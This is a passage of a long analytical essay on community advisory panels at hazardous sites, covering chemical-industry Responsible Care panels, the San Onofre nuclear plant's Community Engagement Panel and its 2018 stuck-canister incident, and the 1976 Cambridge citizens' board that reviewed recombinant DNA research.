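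King and Lenox did not conclude that the programme had made its members worse. In a second analysis that allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That analysis had limited statistical power, because only firms that joined or left during the period provided evidence of the programme's effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier. Neither analysis found that membership sped up a firm's improvement, which King and Lenox attributed to the lack of penalties for firms that signed up and did little.

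The result is much weaker evidence about community panels. King and Lenox recorded which firms belonged to the association but not which plants had a panel, and only one of the six codes covered community relations. Many members' plants probably had no panel. Members owned about a third of the plants in the data, or roughly 750 in an average year, while Burton counted about 375 panels in 1999. Some panels cover several plants, so the number of plants with a panel could be higher. Panels also spend time on smells, traffic, alarms and accident planning, which a count of toxic releases doesn't measure.

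A test of the panels' effects would compare plants with and without one, before and after each panel began. The comparison could still mislead, because companies often created panels at plants that were already in trouble. Sybron set up its panel after a chemical release sent residents to hospital and a fire severely injured two workers. Any later fall in its emissions might have been due to scrutiny from regulators rather than the panel.

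### The national panel

The Chemical Manufacturers Association also had its own Public Advisory Panel, which advised on Responsible Care nationwide from 1989. *A Valedictory Message from the American Chemistry Council Public Advisory Panel* (2001) is the members' account of their work. About 15 unpaid people served at any one time. They met on more than 49 weekends and put in an estimated 10,000 hours in total, or about 55 hours a year each.

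The panel was only partly a lay body. Its last members included a professor of environmental health, a chemical engineer active in the Sierra Club, a philosopher and a community organiser who had worked for a labour organisation for 15 years. One member also sat on Vulcan's panel in Wichita.

The members say they helped to shape the programme's codes, encouraged companies to set up local panels and pressed for standard public reporting. Their most important claim is that they convinced the industry to accept a first form of outside evaluation, called Management Systems Verification. The evaluation addressed one of the weaknesses King and Lenox identified. But King and Lenox report that industry leaders were publicly calling the programme's performance disappointing by 1998, so the panel was not the only source of pressure. In their message, the members do not separate the panel's contribution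 from that of the industry leaders.

The panel had little influence on the industry's lobbying. The philosopher Ernest Partridge, who joined in 1994, recalls in *Corporate Self-Regulation* that lobbying and public relations were the members' main concern every year. They had heard from outside sources that industry officials had met Republican leaders in Congress and virtually written a revision of the Clean Water Act. The panel objected, but it had no research budget or staff to investigate. The association chose the panel's members and speakers and, by Partridge's account, set its agenda, although the farewell message says members initiated some items.

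Climate change was equally hard to discuss. Partridge asked a vice-president of the association about its position, and the vice-president said the subject would come up that evening. It did not, and Partridge got no answer to the email he sent afterwards.

Partridge dates the panel's decline to the late 1990s. The association cut the panel's meetings from four a year to three and shortened them from three days to two. Staff increasingly presented settled policies instead of drafts, and handed out reports that had been in print for weeks or months. Partridge thinks that the executives who founded Responsible Care were retiring and that their successors were more defensive and more interested in politics.

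In 2000 the association renamed itself the American Chemistry Council and adopted the slogan "Good Chemistry Makes it Possible", again without consulting the panel. The panel's members disliked the name and were scathing about the slogan. That October, staff told them that the council was reviewing its "public dialogue processes" and would telephone with a decision in mid-November. The council telephoned in December, a couple of days after the Supreme Court had settled the presidential election in favour of George W. Bush, to say that it was ending the panel.

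The council's official reason for closing the panel was a restructuring of its public dialogue. Partridge suspects that the council waited for the election because it would need a public panel less under a Republican government. He admits that this is speculation, and a late phone call is weak evidence for it. The farewell message contains a simpler and more persuasive complaint, that the council had given the panel selected information but had not effectively sought its views on important changes.

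A new group of prominent people, the Leadership Dialogue, was to deal directly with the council's president. The old panel advised its successors to insist on being involved early, helping to set the agenda and having more sceptics than supporters as members. According to Partridge, the new group had also closed by 2006.

Canada's national panel has lasted longer. The Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *NAP Fall In Person Minutes* (2026) show that members added items to the agenda and that one proposed a future discussion of how the association might address the situation in Sarnia, a centre of the Canadian chemical industry. Some participants had been on the panel in 2013.

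Daniel Green, then a member of the Canadian panel, had earlier got the association's board to focus on two companies whose discharges broke federal fisheries law. John Vincett, who facilitated the panel, describes this in the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Headline Minutes* (2013). Green analysed a company's activities and compared them with what Responsible Care was supposed to mean. One of the two companies brought its plant into compliance, and the other closed its plant and moved to Louisiana. The law gave both companies another reason to act, but Green's analysis let him bring the board something more specific than a general objection.

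### Elmira's two committees

The panel in Elmira, Ontario, was independent of the company. The provincial environment ministry asked the local council, Woolwich Township, to form a committee to deal with past and present problems at a chemical plant, including polluted groundwater. The committee began when Uniroyal owned the plant and continued under Crompton and then Chemtura. In 2001 it became a formal committee of the township council.

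Dwight Este, the plant's environment and safety manager, told the story to Canada's national panel in 2013. He said the first committee had been instrumental in setting the direction of the clean-up and improving the plant's environmental performance. Pat McLean, a panel member who had once chaired the Elmira committee, added her own recollections.

Relations between the company and the committee it later praised had not always been so good. McLean said that the company "went into denial" between late 1999 and 2001. The committee hired a firm to review the company's work, and the industry association helped bring the company back to the table. At one point, members worried about being sued over things they had said.

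In 2010 the township elected a new mayor, and the committee did not exist for about six months. When it returned, Este said, the mayor appeared to have picked the members himself, and he chaired it for the first half-year. Two members resigned and another was removed before the new committee's first official public meeting. The national panel heard two explanations for the change: members had left the old committee because of its unprofessional atmosphere, and the mayor had wanted his own process.

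Este found the new committee "somewhat adversarial" and thought it did not understand the difficulties of the clean-up. He complained that most meetings had to be public, that members were trapped by the past and that one person on the committee's technical working group seemed to be influencing the whole process. Some of these complaints may have been fair, but a critic of the plant would also want public meetings and members who remembered its past, and Este and McLean both had reasons to prefer the first committee.

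The company could not dismiss its new critics, so it looked for other people to talk to as well. It held two facilitated meetings with representatives of the committee and consulted former members. It also began to review its relations with other local groups and to look for ways to reach the broader community directly.

The dispute affected the company's standing in Responsible Care, because the Canadian programme requires dialogue with the community and sends a team to verify it. The team asked for changes in July 2011 and approved the plant only in early 2013, after two more visits and with one dissenting opinion. Bob Masterson, who represented the association at the meeting, said it can tell a company that its dialogue is failing but cannot prescribe a remedy.

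In Elmira, a public authority protected the committee from the company but not from local politics. The township could replace the members, as the Department of Energy did at Hanford, and the company could then argue that the new members did not speak for the community.

### Public relations or a way in

The charge that panels are public relations is based partly on what their promoters have said. Ben Woodhouse, who helped develop the American programme while at Dow, described panels to Australian mining executives as a way of giving a community "some control or feeling of power". He recommended first choosing three or four moderate people who wanted the company to succeed and letting them recruit the rest. The moderates would then restrain members with stronger views on either side.

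Sandman told Burton that former troublemakers who joined a panel learned about the industry's problems and soon sounded "a lot like industry apologists". He called this "outrage reduction" rather than co-optation. He also thought that sharing meals with managers made harsh criticism seem rude. Both effects are forms of capture. Lynn and Chess had already warned that panels could become a means of persuasion instead of bringing about changes in health and safety.

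Stephen Lester of the Center for Health, Environment and Justice, which supports communities in disputes over pollution, said that panels could tie up activists in meetings about secondary issues. He added that companies with operating plants were often afraid of what residents would do with information.

A panel's defenders can argue that it improved on what neighbours had before. When Sybron released a strong-smelling chemical in 1988, the fire department knew so little about the chemical that it evacuated 60 residents. With a panel, residents knew individual managers and could contact them directly. Some sceptics also changed their minds. Pat Smith, of the campaign group Clean Water Action, expected the Lucent group to be "another dog-and-pony show" but found the company more open than expected.

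Both views can be right about the same panel. A resident benefits from being able to call the plant manager, even if the manager set up the panel to keep activists away. A panel does harm when the company uses it as evidence that the community agrees with the company, as Shell did at the hearing on the community inspector, or when residents stop using other means of pressure because they have a seat on the panel.

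A good neighbour agreement, one of the alternatives listed in the EPA guide, can secure more than a panel. It is a contract between a company and community groups that may let the groups inspect the plant and see its information. Some of these agreements are binding, but companies usually sign binding ones only after residents have challenged a permit or after an accident has forced the two sides to settle. Neighbours of a plant with no permit pending and no recent accident may therefore have nothing to bargain with, and a panel may be the only regular access they are offered.

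Sandman himself later seemed unsure what the industry's outreach had achieved. *Responsible Care® in the Community* (Sandman, 2002) offers five explanations for why the public was not impressed. One is that the industry had never really done what it said, and another is that the effort was working and companies should expect less gratitude.

### How common panels are now

Panels still exist, but their current number is unclear. The American Chemistry Council encourages companies in Responsible Care to form them and describes them as a forum for discussing safety and environmental performance. It does not require them or give a total on its community engagement page. Nobody appears to have published a count for 2025 or 2026. Burton's figure of about 375 is more than 25 years old, so it can't show whether panels have since spread or declined.

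Industry documents also still mention Canadian panels. The terms of reference for Chemtrade's Community Advisory Panel give it a role in preparing the community for chemical accidents. The Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *National Advisory Panel* page lists a member who headed an industrial association until 2024 and worked with regional community panels in that role. But the Canadian association had only 54 member and partner companies in 2013 and was worried about losing more. Masterson told the national panel that once a company left the Canadian programme, its dialogue with the community declined.

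## The community panel at the San Onofre nuclear plant

In 2014 Southern California Edison set up a community panel, much like those at chemical plants, for the San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station (SONGS) on the coast south of San Clemente, California. Edison and its three co-owners had retired the plant's last two reactors in 2013 because of faulty steam generators. They planned to dismantle the plant within 20 years, but 3.55 million pounds of nuclear waste would stay there until somebody found another place for it, according to Voice of San Diego's *What's the Deal with San Onofre's Nuclear Power Plant* (2023).

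No federal rule required a panel. Southern California Edison's *First Public Meeting on Decommissioning of San Onofre Nuclear Plant* described the new Community Engagement Panel as "a channel for factual information" between the owners and the public. Edison also had a practical reason to keep residents' support, because it needed state permits that opponents could challenge in court.

### Members, meetings and money

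Southern California Edison's *SONGS Decommissioning Community Engagement Panel (CEP) Charter* set the panel's initial size at 14 to 18 unpaid members. Four to six are elected officials from nearby cities and counties, and the city councils choose their own representatives. The owners choose the other 10 to 12. The San Onofre Community Engagement Panel's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) show that the members in February 2022 included a school board trustee, a state parks superintendent and people from a labourers' union and an environmental group. The panel is therefore only partly a lay body, like the Alaska council.

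The owners also appoint the chair. The first was David Victor, a professor of international relations at the University of California, San Diego, and an expert on energy markets. He took the job as a volunteer and still held it eight years later.

The panel meets in public every three months. The owners write the agenda in consultation with the chair. Audience members may speak for about three minutes each, for up to an hour altogether. Anything the owners tell the members counts as public information. Members therefore never have to keep the company's secrets, unlike the Alaska council's representatives during the tanker study, but the charter gives Edison no way to show them anything it is unwilling to make public.

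The owners pay for the venue, the support staff, members' travel and a light meal before each meeting. The charter does not set a budget or give members money to hire their own specialists. The chair passes any recommendations to the owners, who have no duty to respond. The owners can amend the charter by themselves and decide whether the panel continues.

### Victor's account

The National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022) summarises a workshop at which Victor described his experience with the panel. He thought the company's ownership of the panel had both advantages and drawbacks. The panel had no real authority over decisions, but it could have more open and informal discussions with the community.

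He credited the panel with helping to bring about radiation monitoring that anyone can follow in real time. The panel also explained to residents that the country had no national strategy for spent fuel. Many of them were surprised to learn that the fuel was staying. Their interest led Edison to study how the whole industry monitors fuel canisters over the long term. The company also reopened the site for walking tours.

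The decision to study the canisters is the one the panel is most likely to have changed, because Victor called the study a direct result of the community's interest. But Edison was already responsible for managing the canisters as they aged, so the panel may have affected the timing and scope of the work more than whether it happened.

Victor had more trouble with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plant. The NRC supplied a great deal of information and expertise but often seemed unsure how to engage with the panel. He suggested this was perhaps because the panel had no formal oversight or decision-making power. The NRC has set procedures for dealing with licence holders, courts and other governments, but the panel was none of these. At Hanford, by contrast, the regulators had signed an agreement specifying what they should do with the board's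 advice.

### The search for somewhere to put the fuel

Many residents wanted the fuel gone, but Edison could not move it without a site willing and licensed to take it. Victor used his position as the panel's chair to press for such a site, and he described the obstacles to off-site storage to a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Prof. David G. Victor* (2017).

Edison's most specific commitment on the subject came from a lawsuit. Opponents, including the attorney Mike Aguirre, had challenged a state permit to store the fuel about 100 feet from the ocean. Under a settlement in August 2017, Edison appointed specialists to advise it on moving the fuel. KPBS's *Edison Names Panel Of San Onofre Nuclear Waste Advisors* reports that they included Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the NRC. The Community Engagement Panel may have made Edison more willing to settle, but the plaintiffs had leverage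 because they could offer to drop their case.

Neither route has led to a new site for the fuel. Mike Levin, the local congressman, set up a separate task force after taking office in 2019. Levin (2026) wrote in February 2026 that proposals for private storage sites in Texas and New Mexico had stalled amid legal, political and community opposition. The panel was still discussing recycling and disposal that June.

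### The critics

Ace Hoffman, an anti-nuclear activist from nearby Carlsbad, called the panel "hand-picked" in *Regarding David Victor, Chairman of Southern California Edison's Citizens Engagement Panel* (2014). He was angry that Victor had told the NRC there was too much emphasis on spent fuel. In a later post, Hoffman (2015) complained that Victor cut off activists' questions even when Edison was willing to answer them, and that the outside experts who briefed the panel were not experts on nuclear waste.

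Hoffman opposed nuclear power altogether, and a chair who has an hour for public comment has to cut some people off. But his first complaint describes the charter fairly well, because the owners do pick most of the members. In April 2015 Glenn Pascall of the Sierra Club replaced Gene Stone of Residents Organized for a Safe Environment, according to Southern California Edison's *San Onofre Community Engagement Panel to Discuss Security, Used Fuel Storage* (2015). Environmentalists kept a seat, but under the charter the owners chose which of them filled it. Hoffman's point about the fuel also still holds, since the fuel will probably be the last thing to leave.

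### The canister that stuck

By 2018 Edison's contractor, Holtec, was moving the fuel from cooling pools into canisters and lowering them into underground vaults. On 3 August a canister weighing about 50 tons caught on a metal ring near the top of its vault. The crew thought the canister had reached the bottom and kept lowering the slings until they went slack. For about 45 minutes only the ring held the canister up, and it would have fallen 17 to 18 feet if it had slipped. A technician then noticed that the radiation readings were too high for a canister at the bottom of a vault. The crew lifted the canister, realigned it and lowered it to the bottom.

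The dates below come mainly from the inspection report by the NRC (2018) and from NRC's *Special Inspection Activities Regarding Cask Loading Misalignment*.

| Date in 2018 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | The canister sticks shortly before 1 p.m.; Edison halts all lifting at 6 p.m. | Edison and Holtec |
| 6 August | Edison informally tells the NRC's regional office about a "near-miss or near-hit" | The NRC |
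| 7 August | Edison agrees not to resume loading until the NRC has inspected | |
| 9 August | A worker describes the incident at the panel's meeting | The panel and the public |
| 24 August | The NRC announces a special inspection | |
| 14 September | Edison files the formal report, which was due within 24 hours of the incident | |
| 28 and 29 November | The NRC issues its findings and presents them to the panel | |

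The worker was David Fritch, a contract employee who described himself as an industrial safety specialist. "I may not have a job after this, but that's okay," he said during public comment, according to Stab Magazine's *Whistleblower From San O' Nuke Plant Comes Forward*. He blamed "gross errors" by two individuals and objected that the public had not heard about them.

Edison had known about the incident for six days, and the NRC for three. In a statement the next day, Edison wrote that it had discussed its corrective steps at the panel's meeting. Ray Lutz, a critic of the company, says in *San Onofre Canister Drop Incident* (2019) that Edison did not report the incident until Fritch had spoken. Both accounts may be true if Edison discussed the steps in reply to Fritch. Fritch's complaint supports Lutz's account, as does Victor's remark that he had spent the hours since the meeting trying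 to find out what had happened.

An Edison manager could have told the meeting that a canister had stuck, that loading had stopped and that the NRC knew, without giving the details that concerned individual workers. Edison could fairly say that it had little time to put the incident in the meeting papers, which the charter asks the owners to send out five days ahead, but that did not prevent a manager from announcing it at the meeting. The charter did not require an announcement, because the owners promise only "regular decommissioning updates".

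### What the panel could do about it

Victor asked Edison for a statement that night and promised to make it public. In an interview the next day for KPBS's *Safety Inspector Describes Near Accident During San Onofre Community Panel Discussion*, he called the incident a workplace safety issue with no danger "on the nuclear side", because the canisters could withstand much larger drops. He also thought the possible fall was much less than 18 feet and that the NRC's formal reporting rules probably did not apply.

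The NRC's findings contradicted Victor on the height of the drop and on the reporting rules. Its inspectors also pointed out that the storage system's safety analysis did not cover such a fall. Edison later calculated that a canister would survive a 25-foot drop, so Victor's reassurance may have been right, but the NRC was still checking Edison's work in November. Victor had said he saw no evidence that the site had been close to an accident, but Edison had already described the incident to the NRC as a near miss.

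Victor spoke within a day of hearing the news, and he said that Edison owed the panel a full report. Still, his information presumably came largely from the company, and the panel had no specialist of its own to question it. The Alaska council hired an investigator when workers in Valdez brought it their worries, but the San Onofre panel could only ask Edison, its sponsor, and wait for the regulator.

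The inspectors learned much more than Fritch had disclosed. On 22 July another crew had struggled for 90 minutes to lower a canister, a job that should have taken 15, and Edison had not entered the problem in its system for correcting faults. Neither of the two workers handling the canister on 3 August had done his assigned job in a real lowering before. A foreman said the man guiding it was chosen mainly because he had received little radiation so far. The dummy canister for training was also narrower than the real ones, so it was easier to fit into the vault.

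Edison said it reported the event late because it had originally judged that no report was required (ExchangeMonitor, 2018). It filed only after NRC staff prompted it. In March 2019 the NRC fined the company $116,000 for the missing protection against a drop and for the late report. Loading resumed later that year, after Edison revised its training, procedures, equipment and reporting.

Edison had already suspended the loading and agreed to an inspection when Fritch spoke, so his speech did not stop the loading. Eight days after the speech, the NRC decided to carry out a special inspection. Victor had predicted that public attention would make the agency look closely, but the NRC already knew about the incident and says it applied its standard criteria, so it might well have sent inspectors anyway. The speech's clearest effect was to inform residents, who heard about the incident from someone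 who worked at the site 15 days before the NRC announced its inspection.

The panel provided a regular public meeting with an open microphone, which was useful but depended on a worker's willingness to risk his job. Victor later said the mishap had set important relationships back several steps and that repairing them took a total overhaul of communications. There are signs that practice has changed. In 2025 Edison emailed members about an NRC violation and an oil leak from a transformer, according to the San Onofre Community Engagement Panel's *SONGS CEP Compilation of Email Communications* (2025).

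### The NRC's advice on local boards

In January 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to identify good practice for local advisory boards at closing reactors. NRC staff held 11 public meetings and two webinars, and collected 1,235 comments from 216 people and organisations. The NRC sent its report, *Best Practices for Establishment and Operation of Local Community Advisory Boards*, to Congress in July 2020.

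The NRC listed 12 sites with current or former decommissioning boards. Plant owners sponsored nine of the boards, states sponsored two, and a local government sponsored one. The NRC encouraged communities to form more boards and recommended that they start early, write a charter, recruit varied members, open their meetings to the public where possible, and secure dedicated funding and access to experts or training.

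The NRC did not settle the most contested questions. Some commenters wanted the owner to take part because it had the knowledge and the money, while others feared its influence over who became a member. Many thought a board should choose and retain its own experts. The NRC reported that view, but in its final list it asked only for "access to technical experts or specific training", which an owner could satisfy by sending its own engineers.

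In *Comment on FR Doc # 2019-24923* (2019), Seth Tuler, a researcher on public participation, objected that Congress had described the boards' purpose as communication and information exchange. He argued that boards should advise people who would listen and respond. He wanted states to set up the boards because plant owners have a financial conflict of interest. He proposed that boards control their own agendas and commission independent assessments, and that an outside body review owners' claims that information is proprietary. He cited the Fernald board as a model, but attributed its success to how people had run and supported it, not to its legal form.

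When the canister stuck, the San Onofre panel already had much of what is on the NRC's list, including a charter, a varied membership and regular public meetings. The list does not include a duty to tell a board promptly about accidents or to respond to its advice, so a panel could meet every item and still learn of the next incident from a whistleblower.

Victor himself had advised the NRC in 2014 not to make panels compulsory, because a rule could not capture the differences between communities, according to ExchangeMonitor's *SONGS CEP Chair Champions Local Influence in Decommissioning* (2014). That is a good argument against prescribing who sits on a panel or how often it meets, but a weaker one against requiring owners to tell their panels about incidents, since residents near any reactor would want to know.

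The NRC does not appear to have turned its advice into requirements. The NRC's *Agency Activities in Response to a Portion of the Nuclear Energy Innovation*, its page on the project, was current as of October 2025 and lists no step after the 2020 report. In January 2024, NRC staff asked the commissioners to approve a broader rule on closing reactors, but it is unclear whether that rule covers local boards. Four senators have since proposed the U.S. Senate's *Nuclear Plant Decommissioning Act of 2025* (2025), which would require NRC approval for decommissioning plans and consultation on them with state, tribal and local governments.

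## The Cambridge residents who reviewed genetic engineering in 1976

In 1976, a board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, advised a city council that had already interrupted the research under review and could ban it. The San Onofre panel, by contrast, could only question the plant's owner and wait for a regulator to act. The Cambridge board answered to the city, not to Harvard University, which wanted to do the research. It was temporary, which makes it closer to a public panel than to a standing board, although the city manager picked the members himself.

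### The technique and the laboratory

In recombinant DNA research, scientists join DNA from different organisms, typically by inserting a gene from one species into a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides. In *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, a history of the dispute, Leber (2025) explains that biologists had long known that DNA recombines within a species. In the early 1970s they learned to move genes between species, which promised a way to study how genes work and cause disease.

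The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some of the first work, by Paul Berg's team at Stanford, involved a virus that causes tumours, and nobody knew what would happen if bacteria with genes from such a virus got into people. Ruth Hubbard, a Harvard biologist, warned that laboratory workers would carry the bacteria out on their clothes, hair and skin. Her colleague Mark Ptashne called the risk of creating a dangerous organism "purely hypothetical".

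Biologists themselves had raised the alarm. In 1974 leading researchers agreed to postpone some experiments. In February 1975, 155 participants, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, California, and decided to let the work resume under rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that pays for much American medical research, published the rules on 23 June 1976. The rules combined physical barriers, graded from P1 to P4, with biological ones, meaning host bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Jonathan King, a biochemist and activist, objected that the NIH was regulating research it also funded, and compared this to letting the tobacco industry write the rules on tobacco safety.

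Ptashne wanted to convert two rooms at Harvard into a P3 laboratory, with $500,000 from the NIH. A committee of Harvard scientists judged the plans safe, and a second university committee approved the experiments on 4 June. The second committee's chairman, Francis Pipkin, told The Harvard Crimson that "there is no evidence from which to decide", but that there was no reason to think the work "ultra-dangerous" (*Rosovsky Approves DNA Research Lab*). His answer was candid, but it did not explain why Harvard should decide the question for its neighbours.

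Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned of the plan from a local weekly. He talked to Hubbard and her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald, and proposed a public hearing. Vellucci had quarrelled with Harvard for years over its tax privileges. He had also found that warning reporters about Frankenstein got the story printed. "So I played Frankenstein to the high heavens," he later told the researcher Rae Goodell.

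The council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July. In the transcript of *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), MIT's film of the first hearing, Vellucci tells the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", by which he meant jargon. Some of the questions were theatrical, but one councillor, David Clem, found a weakness in Ptashne's case. Ptashne wanted to do the experiments because so little was known about the genes of higher organisms, yet he claimed to know enough to rule out danger.

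Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA experiments. Ptashne protested that this would stop much of the work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), including experiments at lower levels of containment. The council instead voted five to four to impose a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion*, an account by Science for the People, an activist group that opposed the research. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* describes a halt to all recombinant DNA research and a four-month extension, while other accounts give three months for the extension. A four-month extension would have lasted until 7 February 1977, the day the council passed its ordinance.

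### Nine residents, no geneticists

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In his letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two proposals for its membership. Some people had suggested a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the partisans would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. Others wanted biologists and geneticists, but the dispute was among scientists, and he thought it would be "extremely difficult" to find any without preconceived views. He also mentioned the problems that could arise if scientists controlled experiments in which they had a stake.

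Sullivan instead contacted residents from different walks of life. His letter names nine:

- the city's health commissioner, Francis Comunale, as chairman;
- a businessman and former mayor, Daniel Hayes, as vice-chairman;
- a doctor certified in infectious diseases;
- a public health nurse and social worker;
- a nun who was secretary to the board of a Catholic hospital;
- a former councillor who had chaired the health and hospitals committee;
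- a structural engineer;
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee;
- Sheldon Krimsky, who helped run a programme in urban, social and environmental policy at Tufts University.

None of the members did biological research, but they were not a random sample of the city. Five had a professional or official connection with health, and two had sat on the council that would receive their advice. Cambridge Day (2026), in a fiftieth-anniversary article, gives the number of members as seven. Comunale may have left before the end, because the city had an acting health commissioner by January 1977.

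Sullivan asked them whether research at the P3 level "may have any adverse effect on public health within the City". They were to review the new federal rules, containment methods, compliance monitoring and procedures for accidents such as a fire. He gave them the NIH guidelines and extensive material from both sides. With his approval, they could hire scientific consultants and clerical help, and call on city staff. They could also request laboratory designs and reports from the universities' own safety committees.

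This put the board in a better position to get information than most boards at hazardous sites. It could not force the universities to hand anything over, but Harvard would have been unwise to refuse while the moratorium lasted.

### A hundred hours

The members met twice a week for about four months. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. That comes to roughly 35 meetings of just under three hours each. By comparison, members of the military's clean-up boards typically received 10 to 15 hours of training for work that lasted years.

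The board acted like a jury. It heard the arguments for and against and cross-examined the scientists who made them. This suited people who could not do the experiments or check the calculations themselves. A member who can't tell whether a claim about bacterial survival is true can still ask a scientist who disputes it exactly what is wrong with it, then put the answer to the scientist who made the claim.

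The method works less well if one side is much better prepared, because a board can judge only the case each side is able to put together. In a court, each side has a lawyer, but the scientists who opposed the laboratory had no organisation behind them. Goodell found that some biologists kept their doubts to themselves because they feared isolation or being dismissed as left-wing "kooks". Harvard and MIT, meanwhile, ran a public relations campaign during the hearings and enlisted leading biologists, including Berg and the Nobel laureate James Watson, to write to the mayor. According to Cambridge Day, the supporters had the more polished argument, and the existing data supported them.

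Both camps nevertheless respected the result. Wald, who opposed the research, said the board had "exercised sober judgement", as The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* reported in January 1977. His praise counts for more than a supporter's, because the decision had gone against him. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed.

### The safeguards and the ordinance

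The board reported to the health commissioner on 21 December 1976, and the council received the recommendations on 5 January 1977. The members agreed unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines if the universities accepted some further conditions. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) sets these out:

- Each institution must write a manual of procedures and submit it to the city, and all laboratory staff must have safety training.
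- The institution's own biohazards committee must include people from several disciplines, a representative of the technicians and at least one outside member of the community, whom the city's Health Policy Board should approve.
- Every P3 experiment must also use host bacteria that meet at least the EK2 standard, an NIH certification for weakened strains.
- Institutions must check that the host strain is pure and test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
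- They must try in good faith to detect whether the organisms survive in laboratory workers, including in their intestines.
- They must fully investigate any unusual illness among workers and report it to the health commissioner.

With several of these conditions, the board turned general fears raised at the hearings into things a laboratory could test. Checking workers' intestines and medical records could show whether they were carrying bacteria out of the building, as Hubbard had warned. Under the EK2 rule, only a weakened strain would escape if the physical barriers failed.

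The council passed the ordinance on 7 February by nine votes to none. Vellucci, who had announced before the first hearing that he was against the project, voted for it. Dalton described the vote in *City Council Approves DNA Research* as ratifying the board's recommendations.

The law also banned any experiment that the NIH considered too hazardous for P3 with EK2 containment. Violations carried a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. Closure was the more serious threat, since the fine would have taken almost seven years to reach the $500,000 that the NIH was spending on the Harvard rooms. If the NIH later allowed an experiment at a lower level of containment than its June 1976 rules required, a new Cambridge Biohazards Committee had to approve the change before it applied in the city.

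### Why the advice became law so quickly

The Cambridge board produced only one report, compared with the Hanford board's 326 pieces of advice in 32 years, and the council made the report's main recommendations law within seven weeks.

The board's question was narrow enough to answer, and the board did not have to set priorities for a whole site or keep up with a stream of new decisions. The moratorium also gave it a deadline. Delay hurt Harvard because the universities could not start P3 work until they had an answer. At most of the hazardous sites, a sponsor could wait, because the plant kept running or the waste stayed where it was while the board talked. Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the controversy, according to Gizmodo.

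The Cambridge council could also turn a recommendation into an ordinance by majority vote, without the agreement of the organisation that would have to obey it. By contrast, the Alaska council could not make the company use the method it recommended for testing the oil terminal's liners. Cambridge councillors had political reasons to adopt the recommendations as well. They had split five to four in July, but now had a unanimous report from people they knew, which they could support without judging the biology themselves.

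The evidence of the board's influence is strongest for the added safeguards, such as monitoring workers' intestines. The ordinance cites the board's report as their source, and nothing suggests that the council or Harvard had already been planning that monitoring.

It is less clear whether the board was responsible for letting the research proceed. The council had split almost evenly over a pause of just three months, so a long ban was unlikely, and without a board the moratorium might simply have expired. The board probably did not save the research from a ban, though it may have prevented a longer dispute.

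### Did the residents judge the risk well?

Krimsky later wrote *Genetic Alchemy*, one of the main histories of the dispute. He argued that "a decision-making apparatus was on trial" in Cambridge, and that the case mattered most because it demonstrated an alternative to leaving decisions to experts. *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (Botelho, 2019) also treats Cambridge as a case of democratic governance, in contrast to the scientists' self-regulation at Asilomar.

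Krimsky was judging a process he had taken part in, and reviewers at the time accused the book of bias. His service also advanced his career. In March 1977 he was the only social scientist on a 20-person National Academy of Sciences panel, which had selected him because of his work in Cambridge, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Remembrances*. Leber thinks that Krimsky and other historians helped turn Cambridge into a myth. He points out that citizen committees were already common in the city and that the councillors had less influence on the outcome than the press and later histories suggested.

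Leber also cites Goodell's objection that this board, unlike the city's other committees, lacked the biological and technical expertise to assess the risk. That is too harsh on a group that included an infectious disease doctor and a public health nurse. But their presence makes the board weaker evidence of what lay people can do. The doctor would have known far more than the other members about how bacteria infect people and resist antibiotics, and some of the best safeguards concern those subjects.

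The board did show that intelligent non-specialists, given a hundred hours and access to both sides, can understand a technical dispute well enough to ask for specific and relevant precautions. It is much harder to show that they got the size of the risk right. Recombinant DNA research has caused no known public health crisis, in Cambridge or elsewhere. It is tempting to count this in the board's favour, but the test used earlier for influence shows why it should count for little:

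likelihood ratio = P(no outbreak | the board judged well) ÷ P(no outbreak | the board judged badly)

If the technique was as safe as it now appears, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is their ratio. A board that had approved the research after an afternoon's discussion, or one that had banned it, would have had the same record. The good outcome is therefore evidence about the technique, but provides very little evidence about the board's judgment.

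The same fact supports the criticism that the board imposed precautions against a danger that did not exist. The NIH relaxed its rules so quickly that by the time Harvard's new laboratory was ready, Ptashne could do his experiments in an ordinary one. According to Leber, nobody ever used the new laboratory for P3 work. But the board had to decide in 1976, when even the Harvard official whose committee approved the work said there was no evidence to go on. Given that uncertainty, asking for a manual, some tests and a weakened strain was a modest response. A fair test of the board would need a hazard that turned out to be real, which this one did not.

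The board's question was also only partly technical. Scientists could estimate the chance of an accident, but Vellucci had asked for a guarantee of "zero risk", which no scientist could honestly give. Someone had to decide how much uncertainty the city should accept in return for knowledge that might benefit people everywhere. Residents had at least as strong a claim to decide that as biologists did, and they had a stronger claim than Harvard.

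### Ratifying what scientists wanted

Critics can also argue that the review gave scientists what they had wanted from the start. Harvard's committees had approved the laboratory before the first hearing, and the board later approved it on terms that The Harvard Crimson called "only slightly more stringent" than the NIH's. The journalist Barbara Culliton described the public debate as two scientific camps "slugging it out in public". On this view, the residents chose between two groups of experts and sided with the larger, better-connected one.

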